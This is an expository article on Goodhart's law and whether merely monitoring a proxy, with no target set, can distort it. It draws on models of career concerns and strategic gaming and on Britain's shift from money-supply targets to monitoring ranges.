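# How monitoring a proxy can distort it when no target is set

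## What Goodhart's law says, and what it leaves open about monitoring

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number which has long been a good guide to something tends to stop being one when people use it to control that thing. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England and made the remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Writers have since applied it beyond monetary policy to education, health care, policing and machine learning, nearly always as a warning about targets. But much measurement has no target, and people simply record a number and read it. The best-known statements of the law differ on whether a number can still become unreliable when nobody is rewarded for it.

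A proxy is a quantity that people measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure directly, as when an employer counts hours at a desk to estimate effort. A target is a measure with a stated desired value or direction and a reward, penalty or (for a machine-learning system) training signal attached to it. Monitoring means recording and reading a measure without attaching a reward, penalty or training signal to its value.

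### Three wordings

In an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line". He had said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had picked the measure of the money supply that had tracked incomes and inflation most steadily, and had begun to use it to guide policy. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the one the central bank had targeted seemed to have broken down worst. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened some of them anyway.

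*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) uses wedding rings to illustrate a "regularity", meaning a relation between two things. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. These relations hold while statisticians only count ring sales. But if a government restricted sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales would no longer predict weddings or births.

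The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law at about the same time, and perhaps earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote it in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. In Campbell's version, the more an indicator "is used for social decision-making", the more it is corrupted and the more it corrupts the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell liked to compare Chicago's vote count with its census. People distrusted the vote count despite elaborate precautions, but trusted the census, which had very few. He attributed this to the fact that votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had based a political decision on the census until recently. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

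The best-known version of Goodhart's law is also the shortest: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), but Hoskin had used nearly the same words in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996).

Read literally, Strathern's sentence implies that a measure is damaged only once it becomes a target, so monitoring is safe. Campbell's implies that the damage grows with use, so even a measure that officials only consult suffers some. Goodhart's falls somewhere between the two, since "pressure" could mean a published target or just an informal remark from a superior.

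Strathern doubted that monitoring should be exempt from Goodhart's law, although her wording of the law exempts it most clearly. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, she argued that audit "does more than monitor" and endangers the life it audits. In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), she described how audit conflates visibility as a source of knowledge with visibility as an instrument of control.

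### From a secret survey to a bonus

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "monitored" and "targeted" as the only possibilities. Suppose a help line manager cares how well each worker solves callers' problems, and uses the score out of 100 that callers give afterwards as a proxy. The manager can do quite different things with that score.

| Step | At the help line | Wordings that plainly cover it |
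|---|---|---|
| Secret measurement | The manager surveys callers; staff do not know | None |
| Open measurement | Staff know about the survey but never see the results | None |
| Publication | A screen in the break room shows everyone's score | None |
| Consultation in decisions | The manager glances at the scores before promoting someone | Campbell's, perhaps Goodhart's |
| Reward | Anyone who averages above 85 gets a bonus | All three |

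Secret measurement, open measurement and publication all count as monitoring under the definition above, and the bonus makes the score a target. Consultation doesn't fit well in either category, because the manager has named no desired score but a good one now helps a person's career.

In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies says he used to ask people who favoured affirmative action but opposed quotas how a quota differed from measuring the outcome and acting when it was unsatisfactory. If he is right, almost any monitoring that serves a purpose is a form of targeting. Davies concedes that the argument is not rigorous, and some cases don't fit it. A manager who investigates a low score may take no action after finding that the worker has been taking the hardest calls, whereas a bonus rule would have docked the worker's pay.

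Research on public administration supports distinguishing between the uses of performance measures. In *Public Service Management by Numbers*, the political scientist Hood (2007) divided these uses into targets, rankings and "intelligence". *A Good Servant But a Poor Master* (Asselineau, Grolleau and Mzoughi, 2022) explains that a target compares performance with a standard, a ranking compares units with one another, and intelligence is background information with no fixed interpretation. *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management*, a summary of Hood's research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, credits it with showing that some effects of one use do not carry over to the others. However, the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2013) reports critics' view that rankings can distort work much as targets can,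 for instance by leading teachers in ranked schools to teach to the test. A ranking need not come with a prize, so publication alone may cause a problem usually blamed on targets.

The steps also don't have to come in order. The help-line manager could keep the survey secret and still use it to decide promotions. Staff could not then adjust their behavior to raise their scores, but the manager would be choosing people based on an imperfect number, which causes a separate problem.

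### Two ways for a number to go bad

The phrase "ceases to be a good measure" covers two kinds of damage. Suppose five workers, ranked from A (the weakest) to E (the best), differ in true quality by equal steps. At first, the callers' marks follow quality exactly. Then the staff learn about the survey.

| Worker | True quality | Score before | All rise by 10 | Unequal rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
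| A | 1 | 50 | 60 | 85 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 3 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| D | 4 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| E | 5 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

When every score rises by ten, the result is a level shift. The manager can still tell who is best, and the correlation between score and quality is still 1. But anyone comparing this year's average with last year's will see an improvement that may not have happened, and a pass mark of 85 now lets through two workers instead of one. Anyone who knows the size of the shift can correct the scores by subtracting ten.

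The unequal rises also add ten points on average, so a manager who looks only at the team's mean (80 in both cases) cannot tell the difference. But A, perhaps by pleading with callers for a good mark, has gained 35 points while D and E have gained nothing. The weakest worker now ranks second and the correlation has dropped to 0.4. This is a loss of information, and no single correction will undo it, because the manager would need to know separately how much each worker had gained. (Unequal rises do not always do this. Had the better workers gained the most, the ranking would have survived.)

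Goodhart's word "regularity" refers to the relation between score and quality. Only the loss of information damages that relation. The aphorism's reference to a good or bad "measure" blurs this. Davies makes a related complaint about the change of wording. A thermostat both measures and targets temperature, and a count of smallpox infections remains an excellent gauge of a campaign to eliminate smallpox, because in each case the target is what people care about. He reads Goodhart's law as concerning proxies for the inner state of a complicated system.

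### What can move a score that nobody rewards

At the help line, several things could change the scores callers give, even with no bonus tied to those scores. Staff who know they are being watched may be more patient on the phone, which social scientists call reactivity. They may also expect the manager to use the scores one day and prepare for it. Economists study a version of this called career concerns, in which people work to build a reputation. Publication widens the audience, so a low score hurts a worker's standing with colleagues even if the manager never mentions it. Selection by the observer can affect which scores stand out without any worker changing anything, because a manager who picks out the top scorers also picks out those who had lucky callers. Another reward can spill over into the satisfaction score, as when a bonus for short calls changes how callers feel about the service.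 Finally, circumstances can change, as when a faulty product sends a run of furious callers to the workers who cover it.

Steele's wedding-ring example also shows an outside change. He mentions that the link between being married and being a parent had already grown weaker than in earlier years, so ring sales were becoming a worse guide to births even though no government had tried to influence them.

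These causes need different remedies. Keeping the survey secret would stop staff from reacting to it, but would not fix the faulty product or keep a manager from overrating lucky workers.

### When people mistake the measure for the thing

A number can also do harm by changing how its readers think. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. The paper *Surrogation* (2018) describes managers who lose sight of a strategic aim and act as though the measure were the aim. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) gives the example of an organisation that tracks its progress by customer survey scores. Its employees will probably come to think that the strategy is to maximise those scores, rather than the intended one of giving customers a good experience.

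Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but surrogation also occurs without it. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who coined the term, found that managers relied on the measure more when their compensation depended on it. But they also found the tendency after removing the incentive, and even when chasing the measure cost the managers money. A later experiment by Paul Black, Tom Meservy, Tayler and Jeff Williams came closer to pure monitoring. It gave managers a measure with no incentive pay tied to it, and surrogation still appeared. Telling the managers that the measure counted no more and no less than others did not prevent it.

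So experiments do find surrogation without incentive pay, but the finding is about how managers make decisions. A manager's belief makes the score less informative only if it changes what staff do. Suppose the help-line manager starts to believe that the score is good service and tells staff to read out a cheerful closing script. Scores may then rise while callers' problems go unsolved. If the manager gives no instructions, the score is as informative as it was, although the manager is wrong about what it means.

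### Which versions of the law need an optimiser

Manheim and Garrabrant make the fullest attempt to distinguish the mechanisms. They define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. That definition seems to rule out monitoring, but their four variants need rather different amounts of optimisation. In their notation, a "regulator" has a goal G, can see only a metric M, and accepts whatever has M above some threshold c.

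Regressional Goodhart requires only that someone choose by the score. The model is M = G + noise, where M is the score and G is true quality, so anything with a very high M probably has a high G and some luck. If quality and noise vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, the best guess for a worker who scores 20 points above average is a true quality only 10 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this is the easiest variant to deal with because one can discount for the noise using Bayes' rule. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because discounting corrects the estimate but does not show which of two tall players is good at basketball. Choosing by the score does not make the score itself less accurate. A manager who reads it without choosing anyone loses nothing,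 but must still apply the same discount when judging the top scorer.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A regulator who sought out the windiest sites would have this problem, but so would someone who left a gauge running through a hurricane without having chosen the site. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition counts only the first case as a Goodhart effect, although the readings are equally wrong in both.

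Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene. For example, a regulator who builds enough windmills based on a wind-speed model will change the wind. Similarly, students' scores on two tests may be correlated partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, the scores lose part of what they had in common, and the correlation will probably fall. Monitoring avoids this problem as long as measuring does not disturb anything. That is a safe assumption for a wind gauge, but it is doubtful when people know about the survey.

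The variant of Goodhart's law that matters most for monitoring is adversarial Goodhart, where a second party has its own goals. One form, the "cobra effect", requires an incentive. It is named after a story from colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a form without an incentive, which they name after Campbell. The regulator's metric is its goal plus something irrelevant, M<sub>R</sub> = G<sub>R</sub> + X. The agent sees which metric the regulator has chosen, then selects on its own metric, M<sub>A</sub> = G<sub>A</sub> · X, where G<sub>A</sub> is what the agent wants. If X averages zero, M<sub>A</sub> is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all possible states. But X tends to be high among the states the regulator then picks, so the correlation there is positive. The agent has steered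 the regulator's choice without anyone offering it a payment. It must know that the regulator will choose by the metric, so this form depends on expected use. If nobody would ever act on the number, the agent would have no reason to do this.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to the scheme on two grounds: regressional Goodhart does not feel like anything the original law was about, and "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. Both objections are persuasive for monitoring. The regressional variant describes a reader's error about a number that has not changed. The adversarial variant groups a worker who schemes for a bonus with one who only suspects that somebody may look at the figures later.

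More mathematical work has gone into the case where someone is already optimising the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as someone optimises the measure harder. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails make harm more likely. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and find that when both have light tails, the dependence doesn't change the kind of effect. In both papers, the distortion starts with something pushing the measure upward.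 Explaining why a worker at the help line would push it up when the manager has promised nothing requires a model of what the worker expects the manager to conclude.

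## A model of how being observed creates pressure

Career concerns give workers a reason to impress a manager who has promised them nothing, because the manager's opinion will affect their next wage or job. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) models this mathematically. In its basic version, observation changes how hard people work but does not make their output a worse guide to their talent. Later economists showed that this result fails when people differ in how well they can make themselves look good.

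### Working harder without a bonus

Holmström wanted to check a claim by another economist, Eugene Fama, that managers' concern for their reputations makes explicit incentive contracts unnecessary. The worker in Holmström's model receives each year's wage in advance, so this year's output cannot affect this year's pay. Output is

y = η + e + ε

where η (the Greek letter eta) is talent, e is effort and ε is luck. Employers see only y. At the start, neither they nor the worker knows η exactly, though they share the same rough idea of it. Employers compete for workers, so each year they offer a wage equal to the output they expect.

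Because talent lasts, high output this year raises next year's wage, which gives the worker a reason to make an effort. But employers can work out how much effort the worker will make and subtract it from output. This leaves η + ε, the same quantity they would have seen if nobody had made any effort. Holmström compares the worker's position to a rat race. The worker cannot fool employers, but would look less talented than they are if they slacked off.

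Suppose, for example, that talent and luck each have a variance of 1, effort e costs the worker e²/2, and careers last two years. After the first year, employers give equal weight to their earlier belief about the worker's talent and to the first year's output, so an extra point of output raises the next wage by half a point. The worker adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the resulting gain in wages, which happens at e = 0.5. Everyone adds the same 0.5, because the gain from an extra point does not depend on talent. The squared correlation between output and talent (the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for) is therefore 0.5, the same as it would be with no effort.

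This is a level shift. In the second year the staff have no later wages to influence, so their effort drops to zero and average output falls by half a point. An employer who overlooked career concerns might conclude that the staff had become less able.

In longer careers, effort fades more gradually. An extra point of output in the first year raises the second year's wage by half a point but the third year's by only a third of a point, because employers then have more years of output to average. If talent never changes, employers eventually know it almost exactly, and effort approaches zero. If talent drifts, they never finish learning it, and effort settles at some positive level. Holmström found that this level is efficient only if workers value future wages as much as present ones, so Fama was right only under narrow assumptions. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu,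 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the model and found that the results did not change qualitatively.

Some workers may make more extra effort than others. Holmström also considers a case where effort multiplies talent instead of adding to it. Workers with better reputations then work harder, which widens the differences in output. Employers know everyone's reputation, so they can predict who will work harder and allow for it, and unequal effort is a problem for them only when they cannot tell who is making it.

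### When some people are better at looking good

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study that problem. In their model, people differ in two ways that the observer cannot see. Their "natural action", η, is what they would do if they didn't care about the observer's opinion, and their "gaming ability", γ, is how easily they can push the measure above that natural level. At the help line, η is the score that a worker's ordinary service would earn, and γ might be the worker's talent for pleading with callers for a good mark, or willingness to do it. The manager wants to know η but sees only the final score, a.

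The worker's choice follows from comparing a benefit with a cost.

1. The manager estimates η from the score with a straight-line rule: estimate = b·a + c. The slope b is how far the estimate rises for each extra point of score. A manager with a slope of 1 takes each point at face value, and one with a slope of 0 ignores the score.
2. The worker gains s for each point of the manager's estimate, where s is the stakes. One more point of score is therefore worth s·b.
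3. Moving the score away from its natural level costs the worker (a − η)²/(2γ). At a score of a, one more point adds (a − η)/γ to that cost, so each further point costs more than the last, and costs less for people with a high γ.
4. The worker stops where the extra cost equals the extra gain: (a − η)/γ = s·b. Rearranging gives a = η + s·b·γ.

The score now mixes what the manager wants to know with something irrelevant. The degree of mixing depends on b, which the manager chooses by looking at scores that the workers have already adjusted.

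Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The best slope for predicting η from a is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of a. The covariance is 1, since only the η part of the score moves with η. The variance is 1 + s²b², with the second term coming from gaming. The slope must therefore satisfy

b = 1/(1 + s²b²)

and the squared correlation between the score and η works out to the same number, b.

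| Stakes (s) | Slope (b) | Score the worker chooses | Squared correlation with η | Squared correlation with γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | η | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | η + 0.68γ | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | η + γ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | η + 2γ | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The manager in this example has set no target score and offers no bonus for reaching one. Yet at stakes of 2 the score has lost half its information about service, and at stakes of 10 it mostly measures who is good at pleading. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in general, as stakes rise, the measure carries more information about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

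In the model, showing people's actions to more observers can also make those actions less informative to the existing observers. Suppose the help-line manager alone creates stakes of 2, and a screen showing everyone's scores to the whole company raises the stakes to 10. The manager reads the scores as carefully as before, but the squared correlation between scores and service falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

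Workers in this model change their scores only because they want something, so one could call s a reward, much as Davies argued that measuring an outcome and acting on it amounts to a quota. But a bonus paid on the score has a different effect from a benefit that depends on the manager's opinion. If the company paid 2 for each point of score, whatever the manager believed, workers would choose η + 2γ and the squared correlation would be 0.2. When the same 2 depends on the manager's estimate, the squared correlation is 0.5, because a manager who suspects gaming gives less credit for each point, which makes gaming less worthwhile. At stakes of 10, it is about 0.01 for the bonus and 0.2 for the opinion. In this model, then, monitoring does less damage than a target with the same stakes, although it can still do a lot.

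That protection depends on the manager's scepticism. A manager who learned from a secret survey that scores matched service exactly might keep using a slope of 1 after the staff find out. At stakes of 2, the workers choose scores of η + 2γ, and the manager's average squared error is 4, even after correcting for the general rise in scores. Ignoring the scores and giving everyone the same average estimate would produce an error of 1.

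### Who games matters as much as how much

If γ is the same for everyone, s·b·γ raises every score by the same amount. The best slope stays at 1, and the manager can recover η by subtracting that amount. Stakes of 10 then harm the ranking no more than stakes of 1. This is true of the workers in Holmström's basic model, since they all add the same effort.

Scales with a maximum score are an exception. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that people can bunch at the highest possible score even if they all have the same gaming ability. The help line's original scores ran from 50 to 90 on a 100-point scale. If every worker tried to add 20 points, D and E would both score 100, and the manager could no longer tell them apart.

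How much gaming distorts a score also depends on whether the people who game well are the ones who perform well. Frankel and Kartik expect the two to go together in school testing, because students from richer families tend to have both better schooling and more help with test preparation. They find the opposite plausible for online sellers, since someone unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. In the worked example, at stakes of 2, a correlation of 0.5 between η and γ raises the squared correlation of the score with η from 0.5 to 0.75, because gaming now mostly lifts people who deserved a high score. A correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.25. The unequal rises in the help-line table were damaging in this second way, because the weakest worker gained the most.

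### Correcting a prediction when everyone games alike

Goodhart returned to the case of similar gamers nearly half a century after his remark in Sydney. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a statistician who builds a prediction model from clean historical data and then publishes it. The people it will be used on want a high prediction, and they can alter their predictors (the facts about them that the model uses) at a cost. For example, a lender's model might predict repayment from an applicant's financial records.

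If the statistician applies the old model, its predictions come out too high. Suppose the model has one predictor with a slope of 0.5, and moving that predictor by an amount a costs a²/2. Each person raises it by 0.5, the point at which a small further increase would cost as much as it gained, so the prediction rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Hennessy and Goodhart call this excess "Goodhart bias". With costs of this form, it grows with the square of the slope, so a model that relies heavily on one predictor has a disproportionately large bias.

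The remedy depends on whether manipulation gets harder with the absolute size of the change or with the percentage change. In the example just given, the difficulty depends on the absolute size, and everyone makes the same change. The statistician can leave the slope alone and lower the model's constant term by 0.25. But for some data, such as financial statements, the difficulty may depend on the percentage change, so that someone with a true figure of 20 can add twice as much as someone with 10. Here the statistician must reduce the slope. Suppose, for example, that the clean data gave a slope of 0.75, and that publishing a slope of 0.5 led people to inflate their figures by half. Publishing 0.5 would then restore the right predictions, because someone with a true figure of 10 would report 15, and 0.5 times 15 equals 0.75 times 10.

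Hennessy and Goodhart turn this into a general procedure. The statistician takes a candidate model, calculates how people in the historical data would have altered their predictors if they had faced it, and then checks how well the model predicts from the altered data. Cross-validation, the usual way of checking a prediction model, fits the model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart report that it fails to detect Goodhart bias. This makes sense if the historical data are free of manipulation, because the part used for testing then doesn't show how people will respond to the model.

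The correction makes the predictions accurate but does not stop the manipulation. People still spend resources altering their data, though they gain nothing because the statistician has already allowed for the change. As with Holmström's workers, anyone who didn't do it would look worse than they are. Hennessy and Goodhart find that statisticians who care only about accuracy will therefore choose models that cause more of this waste than is best for society.

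The procedure also requires the statistician to know the costs. Some empirical evidence suggests that statisticians can estimate them well enough to be useful. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, modelled people's incentives to manipulate and used the results to build decision rules that stay stable even when people know exactly how the rules work. They tested this in a large field experiment in Kenya.

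Hennessy and Goodhart acknowledge that Frankel and Kartik's setting is harder, because people there differ in ways that keep the observer from removing the bias, as with the unequal rises at the help line.

### Gaining by paying less attention

An observer who cannot undo the gaming may still be able to discourage it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik find that an observer who can announce a rule in advance and keep to it should react less to the measure than the data seem to justify.

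Suppose the help-line manager announces a slope b, and sets the constant so that the estimates are right on average. Workers choose η + s·b·γ. Multiplying by b, the manager's estimate becomes b·η + s·b²·γ plus a constant. It can go wrong by giving too little credit for good service, since each point of η adds only b points to the estimate, and by giving credit for gaming. With the same variances as before, the average squared error is (1 − b)² + s²b⁴. At stakes of 2:

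| Announced slope | Error from underrating service | Error from crediting gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the earlier example, the manager makes the best use of whatever scores come in, which gives a slope of 0.50. Lowering the slope to about 0.42 reduces the error from 0.50 to about 0.46. When the manager is already using the scores as well as possible, a very small change in the slope adds almost no error by itself, while even a small reduction makes workers game less. Below about 0.42, underrating good service adds more error than the reduction in gaming removes.

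The manager will want to break the promise, though. Once workers have responded to a slope of 0.42, their scores contain less gaming and are more reliable. The best slope for those scores is about 0.59, and using it would cut the error further, to about 0.41. But workers who expected the manager to switch would game more from the start. If the manager always chooses the slope that looks best after the scores arrive, and the workers know it, the slope ends up back at 0.50.

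Competition makes restraint harder still. In Frankel and Kartik's example of college admissions, a single college that gave test scores less weight would have little effect on how much students prepared for the test, and it would choose its own students less accurately than its rivals did. Each college therefore uses the scores as fully as it can, and together they encourage the preparation that makes the scores less informative. A large search engine is better placed to show restraint, because many website owners tailor their pages to it and would respond if it changed its rule.

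An observer can also make restraint believable by arranging not to see everything, because they can't overreact to detailed data they never received. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies decision-makers who learn more from someone by limiting their own view of what that person transmits. In a large class of situations where the decision-maker has two possible actions, this works as well as a binding promise about how to decide.

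A credit score can do something similar when lenders see it instead of the borrower's full record. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), Ball gives the example of a consumer who spreads spending across several credit cards. This lowers the share of available credit in use on each card, which can improve the score without changing the risk of default. If the scoring company gives that share less weight, lenders who see only the score cannot restore that weight. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a score should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history, if that is harder to manipulate.

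All this advice assumes that gaming ability is worthless to the observer. A college might value the persistence that lets a student prepare well for a test, and so want to learn about γ as well as η. In the uncorrelated case with stakes of 2, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that the advice reverses once γ has more than half the weight in what the observer wants to know, and the observer should react more strongly to the measure, because higher pressure makes differences in γ easier to see.

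### What keeps the loss small

When η and γ are uncorrelated, the information left in the measure depends only on one ratio, the stakes times the spread of gaming ability, divided by the spread of natural actions. At the help line, stakes of 10 give a squared correlation of 0.2. The company could raise it to 0.5 by cutting the stakes to 2, by making pleading five times as hard for everyone (perhaps with an outside firm running the survey), or by finding a survey question on which workers' ability to plead varied only a fifth as much. The manager could then improve the estimates a little more by credibly promising to react less to the scores.

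However, Gans and Kominers show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that making a measure somewhat harder to game can increase gaming when evaluations set prices such as wages. Observers trust the measure more, and if gaming accounted for most of its variation, this extra trust can encourage more gaming than the change prevents. Gans and Kominers find that this never happens when evaluations fill a fixed number of places by rank.

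The numbers in these examples illustrate the mechanism, not how much information a real workplace would lose. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised. It uses straight-line rules, and everyone in it understands how everyone else will respond. Real workers may overestimate how closely the manager reads the scores and so game them more than the model predicts, or they may not think about it at all.

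The model applies only to people who know that someone is measuring them and who care what the observer concludes. Workers who know about the survey but do not care have stakes of zero, so the model predicts that they will act naturally. It therefore cannot account for people who behave differently because being observed makes them self-conscious, not because they hope to gain anything. It also does not cover the errors that come from choosing among finished candidates by their scores.

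## The money supply in Britain: targets, then monitoring ranges

Goodhart's law arose after money supply totals, such as the sum of everyone's bank balances, stopped tracking the economy. This happened even though most account holders have no reason to game such a total, because they neither know nor care what the central bank concludes from it.

Economists call such a total a monetary aggregate. Britain has used several, because it is not obvious which assets should count as money.

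| Aggregate | Roughly what it counts |
|---|---|
| M0 | Notes and coin, plus banks' own deposits at the Bank of England |
| M1 | Notes and coin held by the public, plus deposits they can withdraw on demand |
| £M3 ("sterling M3") | Notes and coin held by the public, plus all sterling deposits of UK residents at UK banks |
| M4 | Notes and coin, plus the private sector's sterling deposits at banks and building societies (mutual lenders that specialise in mortgages) |

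M0 and M1 are "narrow" measures, while £M3 and M4 are "broad" ones. An older measure, M3, also included deposits in foreign currency.

A central bank cares about spending and prices, and uses the money supply as a proxy for them. Money and spending are linked by velocity, the ratio of a year's spending to the money supply. If velocity stays at 3, an economy with £50 billion of money spends £150 billion a year, and 10% more money goes with 10% more spending. The proxy still works if velocity rises by a steady 2% a year, because officials can allow for that. It fails when velocity changes in ways they cannot predict.

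### What Goodhart had seen by 1975

Britain had comprehensive money statistics only from the early 1960s, and by the end of that decade there were enough to fit equations to. John Fforde, who had been a senior Bank of England official for years, recalls in his 1982 paper *Setting monetary objectives* that M3 seemed in these equations to have a reliable relation to both incomes and interest rates. The relation to interest rates was especially attractive because it implied that the Bank could control M3 through moderate changes in rates and would no longer need to tell banks how much they could lend.

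Late in 1971 the authorities dropped the lending controls, and the main banks dropped their agreements on lending and deposit rates. M3 then grew much faster than incomes, even though the Bank raised interest rates sharply in 1972 and again in 1973. £M3 rose by £6.7 billion in 1973, nearly three times its rise in 1975, according to *money supply* in Hansard, the record of Parliament. Fforde writes that equations based on the 1960s "proved useless" after the reforms.

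The government did not publish a target for M3 until 1976. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, traces the law to the targeting of M0, but M0 became a target only in 1984. The breakdown that Goodhart had seen by 1975 therefore fits his own wording better than the popular one, in which a measure goes bad after it becomes a target. Officials had relied on the equation when they decided they could do without lending controls, and removing the controls made the equation fail. They were using the regularity "for control purposes" even though they had announced no target for M3.

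### Sterling M3 as a target

The government then set targets for broad money knowing that the equations for it had failed. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson 2010), a memoir and history by an economist who joined the Bank in 1978, cites an internal note from 1977 that found no simple equation for M3. The pound was falling, and the Chancellor, Denis Healey, later wrote that he published monetary targets "largely to placate the financial markets".

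£M3 also had a convenient link to the government's accounts. Its growth equals government borrowing, minus government debt sold outside the banking system, plus sterling bank lending and flows from abroad. A limit on £M3 therefore put pressure on ministers to limit borrowing. Hotson calls the arrangement a "conceit" intended to restrain the state's spending bureaucracies.

The results were erratic. In the table, the growth rates for the first four periods are calculated from quarterly figures in Hansard (1979).

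| Period | Target for £M3 growth | Outturn |
|---|---|---|
| Year to April 1977 | 9–13% | About 7% |
| Year to April 1978 | 9–13% | About 16% |
| Year to April 1979 | 8–12% | About 11% |
| Year to October 1979 | 8–12% | About 13.5% |
| February 1980 to April 1981 | 7–11% | Above the range |
| 1982–83 | 8–12% | Within the range |
| 1986–87 | 11–15% | Growing at 18% a year by October 1986 |

The early targets affected policy. In 1977 the authorities were selling pounds to stop the currency rising, and these sales added to the money supply. Healey decided to let the pound rise so that he could keep to the target.

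Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, made £M3 the centrepiece of its economic policy. Its *Medium-Term Financial Strategy* of 1980 planned to reduce money growth to about 6% by 1983–84. The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* reported in 1981 that £M3 had overshot almost at once. But retail price inflation fell from 22% in May 1980 to 13% in January 1981, and the economy was in recession. Gordon Richardson, the Bank's Governor, compared this to seeing frost on the trees while the garden thermometer showed a warm day. One would conclude that the thermometer was broken. The government cut interest rates twice in 1980 while £M3 was still above its range.

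In his October 1986 lecture *Financial change and broad money*, Richardson's successor as Governor of the Bank of England admitted that £M3 had met only two of its last six annual targets, and had met the one for 1982–83 only after ministers raised the range. Apart from a sharp interruption in 1971–73, the velocity of broad money had risen fairly consistently from the end of the war to 1979, but from 1980 it fell by an average of 4% a year. At that rate, 12% more money goes with only about 7.5% more spending. A constant fall would have been a level shift that the Bank could correct for, but the Governor said the relation between money and spending had become increasingly unpredictable.

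Ministers had by then stopped treating the target as binding. They suspended it in October 1985. According to an answer in Hansard, bringing £M3 back into its range would have required tightening policy, which other indicators did not justify. Ministers set a higher range for 1986–87, which £M3 also overshot, and set none for 1987–88.

### The move to monitoring ranges

Broad money no longer had a target, but the Bank of England's *Measures of broad money* (1987) confirmed that its growth would still count in the assessment of monetary conditions. M0 kept a target, which in March 1992 was growth of 0–4%, although by then the main aim of monetary policy was to hold the pound's value within the European Exchange Rate Mechanism.

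Britain left that mechanism in September 1992 and needed a new basis for policy. The Chancellor, Norman Lamont, set a range of 1–4% for inflation itself in a letter excerpted in The Independent's *Edited highlights from the Chancellor's letter* (1992). He kept the target for M0 and proposed what he called a monitoring range for M4, to indicate the growth "beyond which there would be increasing cause for concern".

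In his Budget speech of March 1993, printed in Hansard (1993), Lamont applied the new term, "monitoring range", to both M0 and M4. The range for M4 was 3–9%, and M0 kept its range of 0–4% under the new name. He said that if one indicator was out of line, it was particularly important to judge it against the others. He then said that M0 might soon grow faster than its range allowed, and that he considered interest rates right as they were.

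Ministers had treated £M3 in much the same way in 1985. Both times, when an aggregate was out of line, they compared it with other evidence and decided not to act on it. But missing a target was embarrassing. The Governor complained in his 1986 lecture that people took every overshoot or adjustment as a sign that the government was relaxing its policy or losing its resolve. Lamont, by contrast, could set a monitoring range for M0 and predict in the same speech that M0 would leave it.

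The change of label therefore gave the government less reason to make the figures look good. It is less likely to have affected anyone else. Savers and companies gained nothing by keeping M4 growth between 3% and 9%. They would have noticed the range only if a breach led to a change in interest rates, and Lamont's speech shows that this was not automatic.

The two aggregates were also not equally informative, although both had ranges. When an MP asked in February 1993 which would take precedence if they gave opposite signals, a Treasury minister replied that spending had in the past been more closely related to M0 (Hansard, 1993).

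### Did targeting break the relation?

There is some evidence that targeting £M3 distorted the measure. The authorities tried to meet the target partly through the "corset", a restriction on the growth of banks' balance sheets. Lenders and borrowers responded by doing business through channels it did not cover. Fforde mentions the suspicion that the controls were achieving only "cosmetic" reductions in £M3. After the authorities removed the corset in 1980, much of this business returned to the banks and inflated £M3 for some months.

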